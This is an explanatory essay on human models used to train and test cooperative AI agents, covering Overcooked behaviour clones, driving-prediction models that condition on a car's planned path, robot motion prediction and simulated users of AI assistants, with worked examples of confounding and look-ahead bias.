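Similar rates of cooperation can also have different causes. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AIs 49% of the time, not a significant difference. But people who defected against an AI were more likely than those who defected against a human to expect cooperation and take advantage of it. Reassuring people that the AI will cooperate might change the behavior of someone who defects out of caution, but it would give someone who is exploiting the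 AI no reason to stop.

The label effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. These are the shares of second players in the Trust game who shared after their partner trusted them:

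| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The gap in Japan was not significant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma Japanese participants cooperated at nearly the same rate with a human (41%) as with an AI (42%). The samples were too small to rule out modestly lower cooperation with AI in Japan, but the difference between the countries in the Trust game was significant (p = .006).

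A modeler with only human-human records would have just the left column. The two rates in it do not differ significantly, so the modeler would build similar clones for both countries. With an AI partner, the Japanese clone would be off by about 10 points and the American clone by about 41, but the modeler could not tell from the records which was less accurate.

### What more human-human records can teach

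With more records of people playing together, a clone can learn how people respond to a partner's actions, such as a trusting move or a broken promise, as long as human partners take those actions often enough. But those records don't show how people behave when they know their partner is a machine, because everyone in them knew they were playing with a human.

One way to fill the gap is to tell people that their human partner is a machine. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 180 people played with a human they believed was a bot. Such data show the effect of that belief before anyone has built the AI, but collecting them requires deceiving the participants.

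Measuring the label effect once and adding it to an existing clone as a fixed correction is risky, because the effect can differ by role and country. In the Trust game, a correction of −41 points, measured on American second players, would be badly wrong for American first players, who trusted the AI as readily as a human, and far too large for second players in Japan.

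## Overcooked models built to adapt to their partner

The 2019 Overcooked clones learned from fewer than 20 games per layout and had no memory of what their partner had done. Since then, researchers have designed human models that need fewer records or better account for differences between people. Each design gives the model some basis for responding to partner actions missing from the records. But neither the 2019 study nor the three studies that introduced the main designs compared the model's response to a specific new action with that of real people.

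### Starting the clone from near-optimal play

A model's *prior* is what it assumes before it sees any data. A neural network normally starts with random weights, so a clone's prior is that people play more or less randomly. If the clone then learns from only a few games, its predictions may stay close to random in situations those games didn't include. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) proposes starting the clone from an agent that already plays well, because people usually play closer to perfectly than to randomly.

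The method works as follows:

1. Train an agent by self-play on a very large range of kitchens (about 10^13 are possible) until it plays nearly optimally.
2. Copy the agent's weights into the clone.
3. Train the clone on human records as usual, which moves its play from near-optimal toward human.

In a variant, the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last, so training on the records could change only how the network turned its internal description of the kitchen into an action.

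A prior gives a reason to choose between the two clones of the nurse that disagreed about the doorway, which the records did not. Training tends to preserve whatever behavior of the near-optimal agent the records don't contradict, so the clone will respond to an unseen action roughly as that agent would. This is probably better than a random guess, but an expert would go round a blocked corridor at once, while a person might wait or get annoyed. The near-optimal agent was also trained only with itself, so it has rarely encountered partners that behave oddly.

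Yang and colleagues tested the method without real people. They wrote a program to play the part of the human. At each step, the program plans how to finish its next task and takes the first action in the plan, except that half the time it waits instead. The researchers set this waiting rate to match human games. They then recorded the program playing with itself in 40 kitchens, trained clones on the recordings and tested them in five other kitchens:

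| Clone | Average prediction error (lower is better) | Play when paired with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1.60 | Never delivered a soup |
| Optimal behavior prior | 1.70 | Reward much closer to the program's |
| Optimal behavior prior, early layers frozen | 1.61 | Reward much closer to the program's |

The clone that never delivered a soup had the lowest error because it predicted waiting too often. The program waits on about 55% of steps, as real players do in this fast-moving game, so a clone can get a low error by usually predicting waiting. If the published figures use natural logarithms, a model that gave waiting a 55% chance and each of the other five actions 9%, regardless of what was happening in the kitchen, would have an error of about 1.41, which is lower than that of all three clones.

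The prior also helped the AI agents trained with these clones. When paired with the program, agents trained with a prior-based clone scored highest in almost all the kitchens, sometimes by small margins. Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than self-play agents.

These results show that the prior makes a clone more competent when records are scarce. They provide little evidence about reactions to a new partner, because the simulated person doesn't learn from what its partner does. Yang and colleagues consider this one advantage of using a program instead of real people, who would have adapted to the agent and complicated the comparison. They also gave their clones no memory, to save computation.

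### Inferring a person's habits during the game

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, start from a standard model of human choice that needs little or no data. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that people favor courses of action with higher rewards, but choose somewhat randomly:

P(sequence of actions) ∝ exp(β × total reward)

The larger β is, the closer the person is to always choosing the best option. This model's weakness is that it treats every departure from the best option as a random error, unrelated to earlier ones. In the paper's example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the person's goal is known, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day.

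Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

"Always take route A" is a slightly worse policy than "always take route B", so it starts with a lower probability. But after four days of route A, it is much more likely that the person follows a policy of that kind. To predict the next action, the model averages over all the policies, giving more weight to those that fit what the person has done so far:

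P(action | state, past) = Σ P(policy | past) × P(action | state, policy)

There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers approximate this distribution:

1. They train a network that receives the state of the kitchen and 1,000 random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each set of random numbers defines a different policy. The training favors policies that score well but also differ from one another.
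2. They draw 50,000 policies and simulate a game with each.
3. They train a second network on these games to predict a player's next action from everything that has happened so far.
4. They apply the second network to a real person's game, and its predictions change as the person's habits become clear.

None of these steps requires recordings of people, provided the modeler knows what the players are trying to achieve.

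As an invented example, suppose half of all policies block an agent at a certain corner 90% of the time, and the other half block it 10% of the time. Before the first meeting, the model predicts a 50% chance of blocking. If the person blocks once, this rises to 82%, and after three blocks it is about 90%, the highest these policies allow.

If the person has learned where the agent is going and stays clear from the fourth meeting on, the model still predicts a 90% chance of blocking at that meeting. The person has to stay clear three times before the prediction falls back to 50%. The model can infer which type of player it is observing, but every type has a fixed policy, so it treats a change in behavior as evidence that the player was a different type all along.

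The formula also does little to determine how these simulated players respond to partner actions they never encounter. If a situation hardly ever arises, the response to it has almost no effect on expected reward, so the distribution barely favors one response over another. The trained network will still predict a response, based on situations that look similar. Both cooks in a simulated game also use the same set of random numbers, which gives them the same habits, so the model doesn't learn from games that pair a person who has one habit with an AI that has another.

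The researchers checked the model's predictions only against people playing with other people. After observing each player for less than three minutes, the model predicted players' actions on three layouts from the 2019 recordings nearly as well as a behavior-cloned network did. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent did no better than chance. The model also learned some players' consistent mistakes, predicting that someone who had repeatedly made a poor move in a certain state would make it again.

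Waiting also complicates these results, because most of the recorded human actions were "stay". A model that Laidlaw and Dragan built from random policies, without any information about the game's reward, seemed to rival both the clone and their own method, largely because it kept predicting "stay". When they removed those actions, the random policies predicted poorly. The clone and their method still predicted better than Boltzmann rationality, although their method was slightly less accurate than the clone.

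### Generating many styles of partner

A single clone tends to average over people who play differently. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model has to infer from the records because they don't contain it. Here it is a list of 16 numbers that represents a player's style, which may include their skill, speed and strategy.

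The model's encoder reads a recorded game and estimates 16 numbers that describe the player's style. Its decoder uses those numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. The researchers train both parts together so that the decoder reproduces the recorded actions while the style numbers stay close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. They can then draw new numbers from that distribution and give them to the decoder to create a new practice partner. An AI agent practices with a different partner in each game.

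Because human games are scarce, the researchers first train the strongest version on 100,000 games between artificial agents. They then adjust the decoder using human games and draw styles from near the human players' average.

This design allows a simulated person to change during a game, because the decoder receives the history as well as the style. How it changes depends on its training games, and none of the human games included an AI partner. Liang and colleagues describe a layout where players can make onion or tomato soup, but one group of artificial agents never learned to use tomatoes. The generative model trained on those agents' games can blend and vary their strategies, but it didn't use tomatoes either.

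The researchers then had 80 people play 60-second games with nine kinds of agent. These are the average scores for five of the agents, grouped by the partners each one trained with. MEP, described earlier, encourages variety in a population of artificial agents.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
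| MEP agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of MEP agents | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generative model of MEP agents, adjusted to human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The last agent scored highest on both layouts. Its lead over the best earlier methods is given as 60% and 43% in the paper's text, but is about 20% and 9% when calculated from the scores above. The 9% lead was not statistically significant (p = .43).

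Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of modeling different styles, because both models learned only from human games. The generative model helped on Counter Circuit (p = .01) but not on Multi-strategy Counter, where it scored lower than the clone, though not significantly. Most of the improvement on Counter Circuit came from adding games between artificial agents.

A better agent isn't proof of a better human model. On Counter Circuit, training with MEP agents, which learned nothing from human data, worked much better than training with a clone. Varied partners can prepare an agent for many situations even if none of them reacts quite as a person would. People in this study played with the finished agents and rated them, but the researchers did not compare the generative model's predictions with what those people did.

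The same is true of a later method that builds on this one. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) trains a second program to search the style numbers for partners that the AI agent handles badly. The program looks for the greatest *regret*, which is the score a simulated partner gets when playing with itself minus its score with the agent. The researchers keep the generative model fixed during this search so that the partners don't learn to sabotage the game.

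They report that the resulting agent outperformed five earlier methods when playing with real people. But the generative model learned only from games between MEP agents, so it isn't a clone of anyone. Searching only among cooperative partners is also a drawback in a model of people, because the search is unlikely to find partners like the participants in the 2019 study who got in the AI's way on purpose.

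### Why testing with another clone hides shared errors

Real people are expensive to recruit, so many studies use a human proxy instead. Laidlaw and Dragan tested agents trained with their human model by pairing them with a clone made from the 2019 games. These agents did better than agents trained with Boltzmann rationality and nearly as well as agents trained with a clone. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) also paired their Overcooked agent with a behavior-cloned human. Their agent estimates from the current game how rationally its partner plays, and they report a 37.6% improvement over earlier methods. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used both proxies and real people.

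Training the proxy and the practice clone on separate games, as in the 2019 study, guards against errors caused by the particular games in each group, but not against errors that both clones share. Suppose people step aside for the agent with probability p in some situation:

Practice clone's probability = p + shared error + error from the first group of games

Test clone's probability = p + shared error + error from the second group of games

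Subtracting one line from the other removes the error the two clones share, so comparing them reveals nothing about that error, however many games they play. Shared errors can come from anything the clones have in common, including records without an AI partner, the same input features and the lack of memory.

For example, suppose an agent can push through a corridor, which earns 20 points if its partner steps aside and nothing otherwise, or take a longer route that always earns 10. The agent is trained with one clone and tested with another. Both clones step aside 90% of the time, but real people do so only 30% of the time, so pushing through earns an average of 18 points with either clone and 6 with a person. The agent learns to push through, and the test supports that choice even though the longer route is better with real people.

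In the study by Liang and colleagues, tests with a held-out clone and tests with real people gave different results. With the held-out clone as the partner, their best method had no great advantage over the agent that had practiced with a clone. With real people on Counter Circuit, it scored 91.1 against that agent's 53.5. The researchers expected the held-out clone to be a misleading proxy here, because an agent trained with one clone can learn to exploit weaknesses that another clone shares, so they did not rely on it to judge clone-trained agents.

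The problem is less severe for Laidlaw and Dragan's model, which doesn't learn from human records and so is less likely to share the gaps in them. But their human proxy was a clone without memory, so the test could not show how the agents would cope with people who change their play in response. They also left out the 2019 study's rule that makes a stuck clone move at random, so a blocked proxy could behave quite differently in the two studies for reasons unrelated to human behavior.

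Their agents with memory did about as well as those without, which the researchers think may be because agents with memory are harder to train. Memory may also have been of little use in this test because the same clone always played the human's part, whereas real players differ from one another.

In their experiment, Yang and colleagues used the same program to generate the training records and to test the agents. Any difference between that program and real people affects both the records and the test, so the test cannot detect it.

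### Poor coverage and missing adaptation

A clone may stand still when an agent blocks its way because it hasn't learned what to do in that situation, or because it can't adjust its behavior based on its partner's earlier actions. More varied training records can fix the first problem, but not the second if the model has no memory.

The clone that Yang and colleagues started from random weights probably had the first fault. It did some of the initial tasks, then got stuck and never delivered a soup. Starting from near-optimal play largely solved this without adding memory, so the lack of memory can't have been the main cause.

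*OvercookedV2* separates the two faults in AI agents. The researchers trained ten agents by self-play on each of the five original layouts, then paired them with one another. Scores fell sharply on three layouts. The agents may have learned incompatible ways of working together, or a new partner may have put them in situations they hadn't practiced, perhaps just by moving at a slightly different time.

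To find out, the researchers paired the agents during training and saved every tenth state from their games. Each agent then continued to practice only with itself, but started its games from these saved states. It never trained with a different partner, so it had no opportunity to agree on a shared way of working. The fall in score when agents played with a stranger instead of themselves was:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Self-play from varied states |
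|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Most of the problem on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit was therefore poor coverage. On Coordination Ring, a large gap remained.

The researchers then designed kitchens in which only one player can see the recipe and has to communicate it to the other. Training from varied starting states usually wasn't enough in these kitchens. In one of them, agents trained this way averaged 161 points with themselves and −55 with strangers. The players in that kitchen have to work out during the game what each other's signals mean, and practice in more situations doesn't teach an agent with fixed conventions to do that. One exception was a simpler kitchen where one player can demonstrate the recipe by starting to cook it. Varied states raised the score with strangers there from 36 to 112.

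All the players in these experiments were artificial, so the results don't show how much of a human clone's error comes from each fault. Poor coverage is also harder to fix in a clone. An AI agent placed in an unfamiliar state can find a good response by trial and error, using the game's score as feedback. A clone has to learn what people actually do in that state, which may not be what scores best, so someone has to put real people there and record them.

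Repeating the blocked-path test suggested for Cramped Room during a game could show which fault a clone has. If the clone is already wrong at the first meeting, it may lack relevant records, or people may be reacting to knowing that their partner is a machine. If it starts out right but becomes less accurate as people learn the agent's habits, the clone is failing to adapt.

In the study by Liang and colleagues, people's scores rose over successive rounds, which the researchers take as evidence that people adapt. But participants met a different agent each round, in random order, and about half described themselves as Overcooked novices, so much of the improvement could have come from learning the game. Testing adaptation to a particular partner would require a dedicated experiment in which experienced players stay with the same agent for several rounds.

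## Driving: predicting how others respond to a planned maneuver

The Overcooked clones learned from very few games, so gaps in the data could explain many of their errors. Developers of automated cars have far more data, since a single log can cover millions of traffic scenes. But a model trained on that much data can still misjudge how people will react to the car, because the recorded drivers had reasons for merging when they did.

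To plan a maneuver, an automated car needs to predict how others on the road will respond. If its predictions don't include any reaction to the car, it may wait indefinitely for a gap in dense traffic, which roboticists call the *frozen robot problem*. Predicting that others will make room allows the car to merge, but the merge is dangerous if they don't.

### Predicting others from the car's planned path

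*Conditional behavior prediction* asks how another driver will move, given the path the car intends to follow:

P(other driver's path | car's path, scene)

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a neural network for this task on driving data from Waymo, a developer of automated cars. The data included the paths vehicles took but not their plans, so the researchers used the paths in place of plans. For each scene, they picked a vehicle at random, gave the network that vehicle's future path, and trained the network to predict the paths of the vehicles around it. They withheld the chosen vehicle's future path in 5% of examples so that the same network could also make predictions without one.

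The training data covered 19 million scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In a test on over 8 million pairs of vehicles, giving the network one vehicle's future path reduced its average error in predicting the other's from 3.49 to 3.14, or about 10%. The benefit was much larger in some scenes. In one, the network predicted that a car would drive straight through an intersection, but when given a second car's path, it predicted that the first would yield.

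Tolstaya and colleagues also calculated an *interactivity score* for each pair, which measures how much, on average, knowing one vehicle's path changes the prediction for the other. One high-scoring pair was two cars slowing side by side because a traffic light had changed. If the network's input doesn't show that the light is about to change, one car's braking is good evidence that the other will brake. But an automated car that brakes at a green light won't make the car in the next lane brake.

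The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlation from causation. They suggest checking how likely the planned path is before relying on the prediction. This check would flag plans that are rare in the log, but it wouldn't help in the traffic light case, since braking at an intersection is common.

### Observing a path and choosing one

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) argues that it is risky for a planner to rely on a model that receives the car's whole path. The model can use the end of the path to predict what other drivers do at the beginning, but those drivers don't know the path in advance and can only react as it unfolds.

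The recorded vehicles were also reacting to other drivers. A driver who accelerates through an intersection has often just seen the other driver slow down, so the recorded path is evidence that the other driver yielded. When a planner chooses the same path for other reasons, the path is not evidence of yielding.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. Let *h_t* be the other driver's movement at step *t*, let *c_t* be the car's, and let "past" mean everything both did before that step. If each reacts only to the past, conditioning on the car's whole path gives

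P(h | c) ∝ ∏ P(h_t | past) × P(c_t | past)

while choosing the path gives

P(h | do(c)) = ∏ P(h_t | past)

The extra factor, P(c_t | past), is the probability that a recorded driver would have made the car's next move. For an aggressive path, it gives more weight to futures in which the other driver makes room, because those are the futures in which people drive aggressively.

Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated cars, each 15 meters from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was traveling at 8 meters per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. They then had the robot car accelerate hard to 10 meters per second. Conditioning on this path implied that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the researchers ran the maneuver in simulation, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when they did, they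 braked much later than the conditional prediction suggested.

In real traffic, nobody knows the correct distribution under do(c), so the researchers tested for one property it must have, which is that what the car does later should not help predict how others move now. They split a six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved predictions for the first two seconds. To do this, they replaced parts of the path with samples from another model and divided the improvement among the parts using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all combinations of the others.

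They applied the test to Trajectron++, a leading prediction model at the time, using nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The figures are the average reduction in position error:

| Part of the car's path | Original model | Model with one input removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

Nearly 40% of the original model's improvement came from future parts of the path. This information leaked in through a component that summarized the whole path before the model began predicting. Without that summary, the model received the path one step at a time, and the future parts contributed almost nothing. The values varied widely between scenes. The researchers expect the bias to matter mainly in the small share of traffic situations where drivers interact closely.

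The flawed model could score higher than the repaired one on an ordinary accuracy test. When the models were scored by the probability they assigned to the real paths, the flawed model was 13.4% better than a model that ignored the car's path, and the repaired model was only 4.8% better. The leak helps predict the log because the log contains no interventions. Simulated users of AI assistants can have a similar look-ahead bias.

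Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks compare accuracy only among models that pass their test. They call passing a basic requirement, because a model can pass and still be wrong about plans unlike any in the log. They also recommend a separate detector to warn the planner when a plan is unfamiliar.

### A merge that looks safer than it is

A model can also pass the test and still mispredict responses to a common maneuver if a hidden common cause influenced both drivers' actions in the records. Suppose half of all drivers are patient and yield to a merging car with probability 0.95, while the other half are impatient and yield with probability 0.15. The merging drivers could tell them apart by cues missing from the log, such as a nod or a wave, and merged in front of 90% of the patient drivers they met and 10% of the impatient ones.

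In 2,000 encounters, this gives:

| Other driver | Encounters | Merges | Yields to the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| Impatient | 1,000 | 100 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

A model trained on the log learns that

P(yield | merge) = 870/1,000 = 0.87

This is correct for the recorded merges, because 90% of them were in front of patient drivers. An automated car that can't read the cues will meet both types equally often:

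P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55

Suppose the planner scores a successful merge as +1, a merge in front of someone who doesn't yield as −4, and waiting as 0. It should merge only if the chance of yielding is above 80%. Using the log's yield rate of 87%, it calculates an average score of 0.87 − 0.13 × 4 = +0.35 and merges. The true yield rate is 55%, so the average score is 0.55 − 0.45 × 4 = −1.25. In 1,000 merges, 450 drivers don't yield, instead of the 130 the planner predicted.

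Feeding the car's path to the model one step at a time doesn't solve this. The merge comes before the response, so the model isn't using future information, and it still learns 0.87. The log includes 100 merges in front of impatient drivers, so a lack of such examples isn't the problem either.

The size of the error depends on how selective the recorded drivers were. If they had merged in front of 60% of patient drivers and 40% of impatient ones, the log would give 0.63, much closer to 0.55. If they had ignored patience, the log would give 0.55. A developer could therefore collect merges at random times on a test track. Recording the missing cues would be better still if the car could also perceive them, because the car could then merge only in front of patient drivers and succeed 95% of the time.

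### Planners that expect too much cooperation

Two planners from 2026 address this general kind of overconfidence. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners often treat the car they control as a leader and everyone else as followers. Such a planner expects others to get out of the way to avoid a crash, so it drives too aggressively.

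They compared five planners in simulation, all built on the same prediction model. In one scenario, the car had to join a road from an on-ramp while another vehicle approached. The researchers varied how cooperative the other drivers were over 20 runs:

| How the planner predicts other drivers | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the car's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Uses only the car's previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
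| One most likely reaction to each candidate plan | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Several reactions to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Several reactions to each plan, with updated probabilities | 0% | 8.3 s |

The last row is the researchers' own method. For each candidate plan, it samples several possible reactions and updates their probabilities at each step of the simulated future. It estimates the risk of collision across all these reactions, so a plan that is safe only if the other driver yields gets a poor score. The method also favors plans that reveal the other driver's intentions early, such as edging toward the lane before merging.

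With 20 runs, the differences are uncertain. The fourth planner had three collisions and the fifth had none, which could easily be chance. A planner with no collisions in 20 runs could still have a true collision rate of 14%. In a separate lane-change scenario, the new method completed 75% of merges, compared with 37.5% to 62.5% for the others. Those percentages fit 16 runs, although the paper reports 20.

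The results don't show that a hidden common cause made the other planners too aggressive. The prediction model had learned from real traffic, while the simulated drivers followed a formula, so the model may have predicted them wrongly. Using a single predicted reaction, or fixed probabilities, could also cause overconfidence by itself.

Edging toward the lane would help in the merging example, though. Suppose 80% of patient drivers ease off as soon as the car edges over, compared with 10% of impatient ones. A planner misled by the log starts with a 90% estimate that the driver is patient. If the driver doesn't ease off, the planner's estimate that they will yield falls from 87% to 68%, below the 80% it needs to merge, so it waits. The correct figure is about 30%, so the planner's estimate is still too high, but waiting is the right decision.

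*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2026) addresses another source of overconfidence. Running a prediction model for every possible plan is slow, so the planner starts with five candidate plans, predicts how others would react to each, and improves each plan while keeping its predicted reactions fixed. The improved plan may differ so much from the original that people would no longer react as predicted. For example, other drivers might make room for a gradual merge but not for a sudden one.

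To prevent this, the planner maximizes

score of the plan − λ × average distance from the original plan

Compared with the default of λ = 0.1, the car made more progress with λ = 0, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another. A much larger penalty, λ = 0.5, reduced progress without making the car any safer.

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested whether predicting reactions to the car's plan was worthwhile. In 30 simulated lane changes, it raised the overall score by 4.36 points compared with predictions that ignored the plan. On a broader set of difficult scenarios, it made almost no difference (−0.14 points). As with the average prediction scores in Overcooked, a broad benchmark can hide how well a model predicts reactions.

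Both planners use a model that generates traffic step by step, and they insert the car's planned movement at each step. Distelzweig and colleagues call this exact conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention on the learned model, because the model cannot use later parts of the plan to predict earlier reactions. The intervention does not correct for traits missing from the log. A model of this kind trained on the merging records would still predict yielding 87% of the time.

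### Predicting traffic with and without the car

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) measures the car's influence on each road user by predicting that road user's path twice, with and without the car present. The squared distance between the two average predicted paths is the car's interactivity score for that road user. A driver who would have to slow down for the car gets a high score, and one who is already through the intersection gets a low score.

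The automated car is present throughout the main training and all the tests, so those data contain no examples of what happens without it. The researchers therefore trained a separate prediction model on simulated traffic without the car, and left that model unchanged during the main training. Training such a model would be harder with logs from the car's own sensors, since the car is in every scene. A developer would need other records, perhaps from roadside cameras.

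The score measures the effect of the car's presence, not of a particular maneuver. The prediction that includes the car is based on what everyone has done so far and doesn't specify what the car will do next. A car waiting at a stop sign could therefore have a high score if others expect it to pull out.

Li and colleagues tested their system on left turns at a simulated intersection with pedestrians and two types of driver. Conservative drivers yielded with probability 0.9 and aggressive ones with probability 0.1, much like the drivers in the merging example. The system learned to infer each driver's type and intention from their movements. It was trained with correct labels from the simulator. Inferring these alone raised the share of completed turns by 76.9% relative to a system that didn't. Adding path predictions and interactivity scores improved the results further.

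They also found that the car had more collisions when it overestimated other drivers' patience, which they tested by randomly relabeling half of the drivers the system considered aggressive as conservative. Relabeling conservative drivers as aggressive made the car wait more and crash less. But real logs don't include patience labels, so a developer would have to infer them.

The tests show that the scores help the automated car drive, but they don't show that the predictions of how others would behave without it are accurate. Li and colleagues could have checked those predictions by rerunning each simulated scene without the car, but they don't report doing so. In one example, two cars had stopped for pedestrians and the automated car could not have affected them, yet their scores were above zero. The researchers attribute this to prediction error. Any measure of influence calculated this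 way will include some of that error, so a small positive score doesn't prove that the automated car changed anything.

### From human partners to robot partners

Robots that work close to people must make similar predictions with much less data. Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) make up for the shortage with records of people working together. Their model, InteRACT (unrelated to the 2026 planner of the same name), predicts how a person's upper body will move over the next second, given where a robot arm plans to reach.

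The researchers trained it in two stages:

1. They trained the model on human movement data, including 270 recorded episodes of pairs of people doing kitchen tasks. In this stage, the other person's position one second later took the place of the robot's plan.
2. They continued training on 217 episodes of a person working with a robot arm. A second person controlled the arm by moving their own hand.

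Because the researchers recorded both the robot arm and its operator, they could match each robot position to a human one. They trained the model to represent matching positions similarly, so that what it had learned about reactions to a human arm would carry over to the robot arm.

On all three human-robot tasks, InteRACT predicted the person's position one second ahead more accurately than models that ignored the robot's plan. Matching robot and human positions reduced the error further. A model trained only on the human-robot episodes did much worse, so the human-human data helped. But the test sets were small. The researchers set aside a tenth of the episodes, or about three for the smallest task.

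These results support using human-human records as a starting point, but they don't show how differently people react to a robot than to another person. Measuring that difference would have required testing the model on human-robot episodes before the second stage of training. The robot's human operator may also have made its movements easier to read than those of an autonomous robot.

The operator could also create a hidden common cause by noticing a glance or a shift in posture that the motion records missed and choosing the robot's move accordingly. In one task, the robot had to wait if the person moved first. A recorded plan to wait is therefore partly a sign that the person has already started moving, and a model given the plan can use that sign. If an autonomous robot waits for some other reason, the person may wait too.

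Kedia and colleagues tested the model only on recorded episodes and leave its use in planning to future work.

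## Simulated users of AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants can log every conversation, so they have far more records of people responding to a machine than robot developers do. The people in those logs usually knew they were talking to an AI, which removes one source of error in clones trained on interactions between people. But the logs only record reactions to the assistant in use at the time, and the company wants to know how people will react to the next one.

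Suppose an airline's current assistant always asks for a booking reference first, while a new one finds the booking from the customer's name. Most recorded customers send a reference number in their second message, which would make no sense as a reply to the new assistant, so the airline needs a simulated customer who can respond to whatever the new assistant writes.

### Which simulated users are clones

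Most simulated users are general-purpose language models prompted to play a person with a certain goal. They are not clones in the strict sense, because nobody trained them on records of what users did in each situation. Their developers trained them to be helpful assistants, so they may be bad at playing an impatient customer.

A developer makes a clone by further training a language model to predict each of a user's messages from the conversation before it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. In their data, users talked only to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024.

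Some simulators start as clones and then receive other training. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model on users' messages, then on people's own explanations of why they wrote them, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of realistic behavior, such as not cooperating when the assistant asks for clarification. After that last stage, how often the model does something depends on the rewards as well as on how often recorded users did it.

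Suh and colleagues tested whether training an assistant with a clone works better than training it with a prompted role-player. They built both from the same language model, used each to train a copy of a small assistant, and had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with the role-player beat the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the clone beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons and beat the role-player's assistant in 57.3%.

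More realistic role-players helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' tasks, the basic role-player's assistant beat the original 55.4% of the time. The win rate rose to 61.3% when the role-player started from real opening messages and had varied personalities, but the clone's assistant reached 68.4%.

So a clone can be useful for training an assistant that never appeared in its records, but, as with human proxies in Overcooked, it may not accurately model how people react. This clone also received a summary of each user's goal, which another language model had written after reading the recorded conversation. Such information can cause problems when the assistant changes.

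### Labels that depend on the old assistant

Developers often want to test an assistant with a particular kind of user, such as a frustrated one. In the usual method, described by Tennenholtz and colleagues, an automated annotator reads each complete conversation and gives it a label, such as "frustrated user". The developer then trains a clone to predict the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far, and sets the label when running a simulation.

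The annotator's label may describe the old assistant as much as the user. If people became frustrated because the assistant gave unhelpful answers, the label "frustrated user" partly means that the user is about to receive unhelpful answers. A clone with this label will write angry messages even to a new assistant that answers everything well.

Tennenholtz and colleagues call this *look-ahead bias*, because the label lets later parts of a conversation influence the simulation of earlier ones. The driving model that received the car's whole planned path had a similar fault. In conversations, a label causes this bias if it depends on what the assistant does next:

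P(label | conversation so far, assistant's next action) ≠ P(label | conversation so far)

In their example, a shopping assistant recommends one of two items, and the user buys it or leaves. Users buy item 1 in 80% of the conversations where it is recommended, and item 2 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. The annotator labels the users who bought an item "buyers" and the rest "non-buyers".

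A new assistant always recommends item 1, so its true success rate is 0.8. The simulation runs as follows:

1. It picks a label at the rate found in the logs, which makes half of the simulated users buyers.
2. The user makes a request, and the new assistant recommends item 1.
3. The user acts according to the label. Every buyer in the logs bought the item, whichever one it was, so a simulated buyer always buys and a non-buyer always leaves.

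The simulated success rate is therefore 0.5 for the best possible assistant. It would also be 0.5 for the worst, which always recommends item 2 and has a true success rate of 0.2.

The researchers derive a formula for the error. In this example, the simulated probability of a purchase is the true probability multiplied by

P(buyer | request) / P(buyer | request, item 1) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625

and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A longer conversation adds another factor of this kind for each of the assistant's turns.

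Neither missing data nor a hidden common cause can explain this error, because the old assistant recommended both items often and chose between them at random. A clone without the label would learn the correct rates of 0.8 and 0.2. But the clone with the label would score better on held-out logs, because the label perfectly predicts who will buy.

### Why the problem grows in longer conversations

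Tennenholtz and colleagues also show that a label can make simulations less reliable as conversations get longer, even if the clone has learned the logs perfectly. They call this *controllability collapse*.

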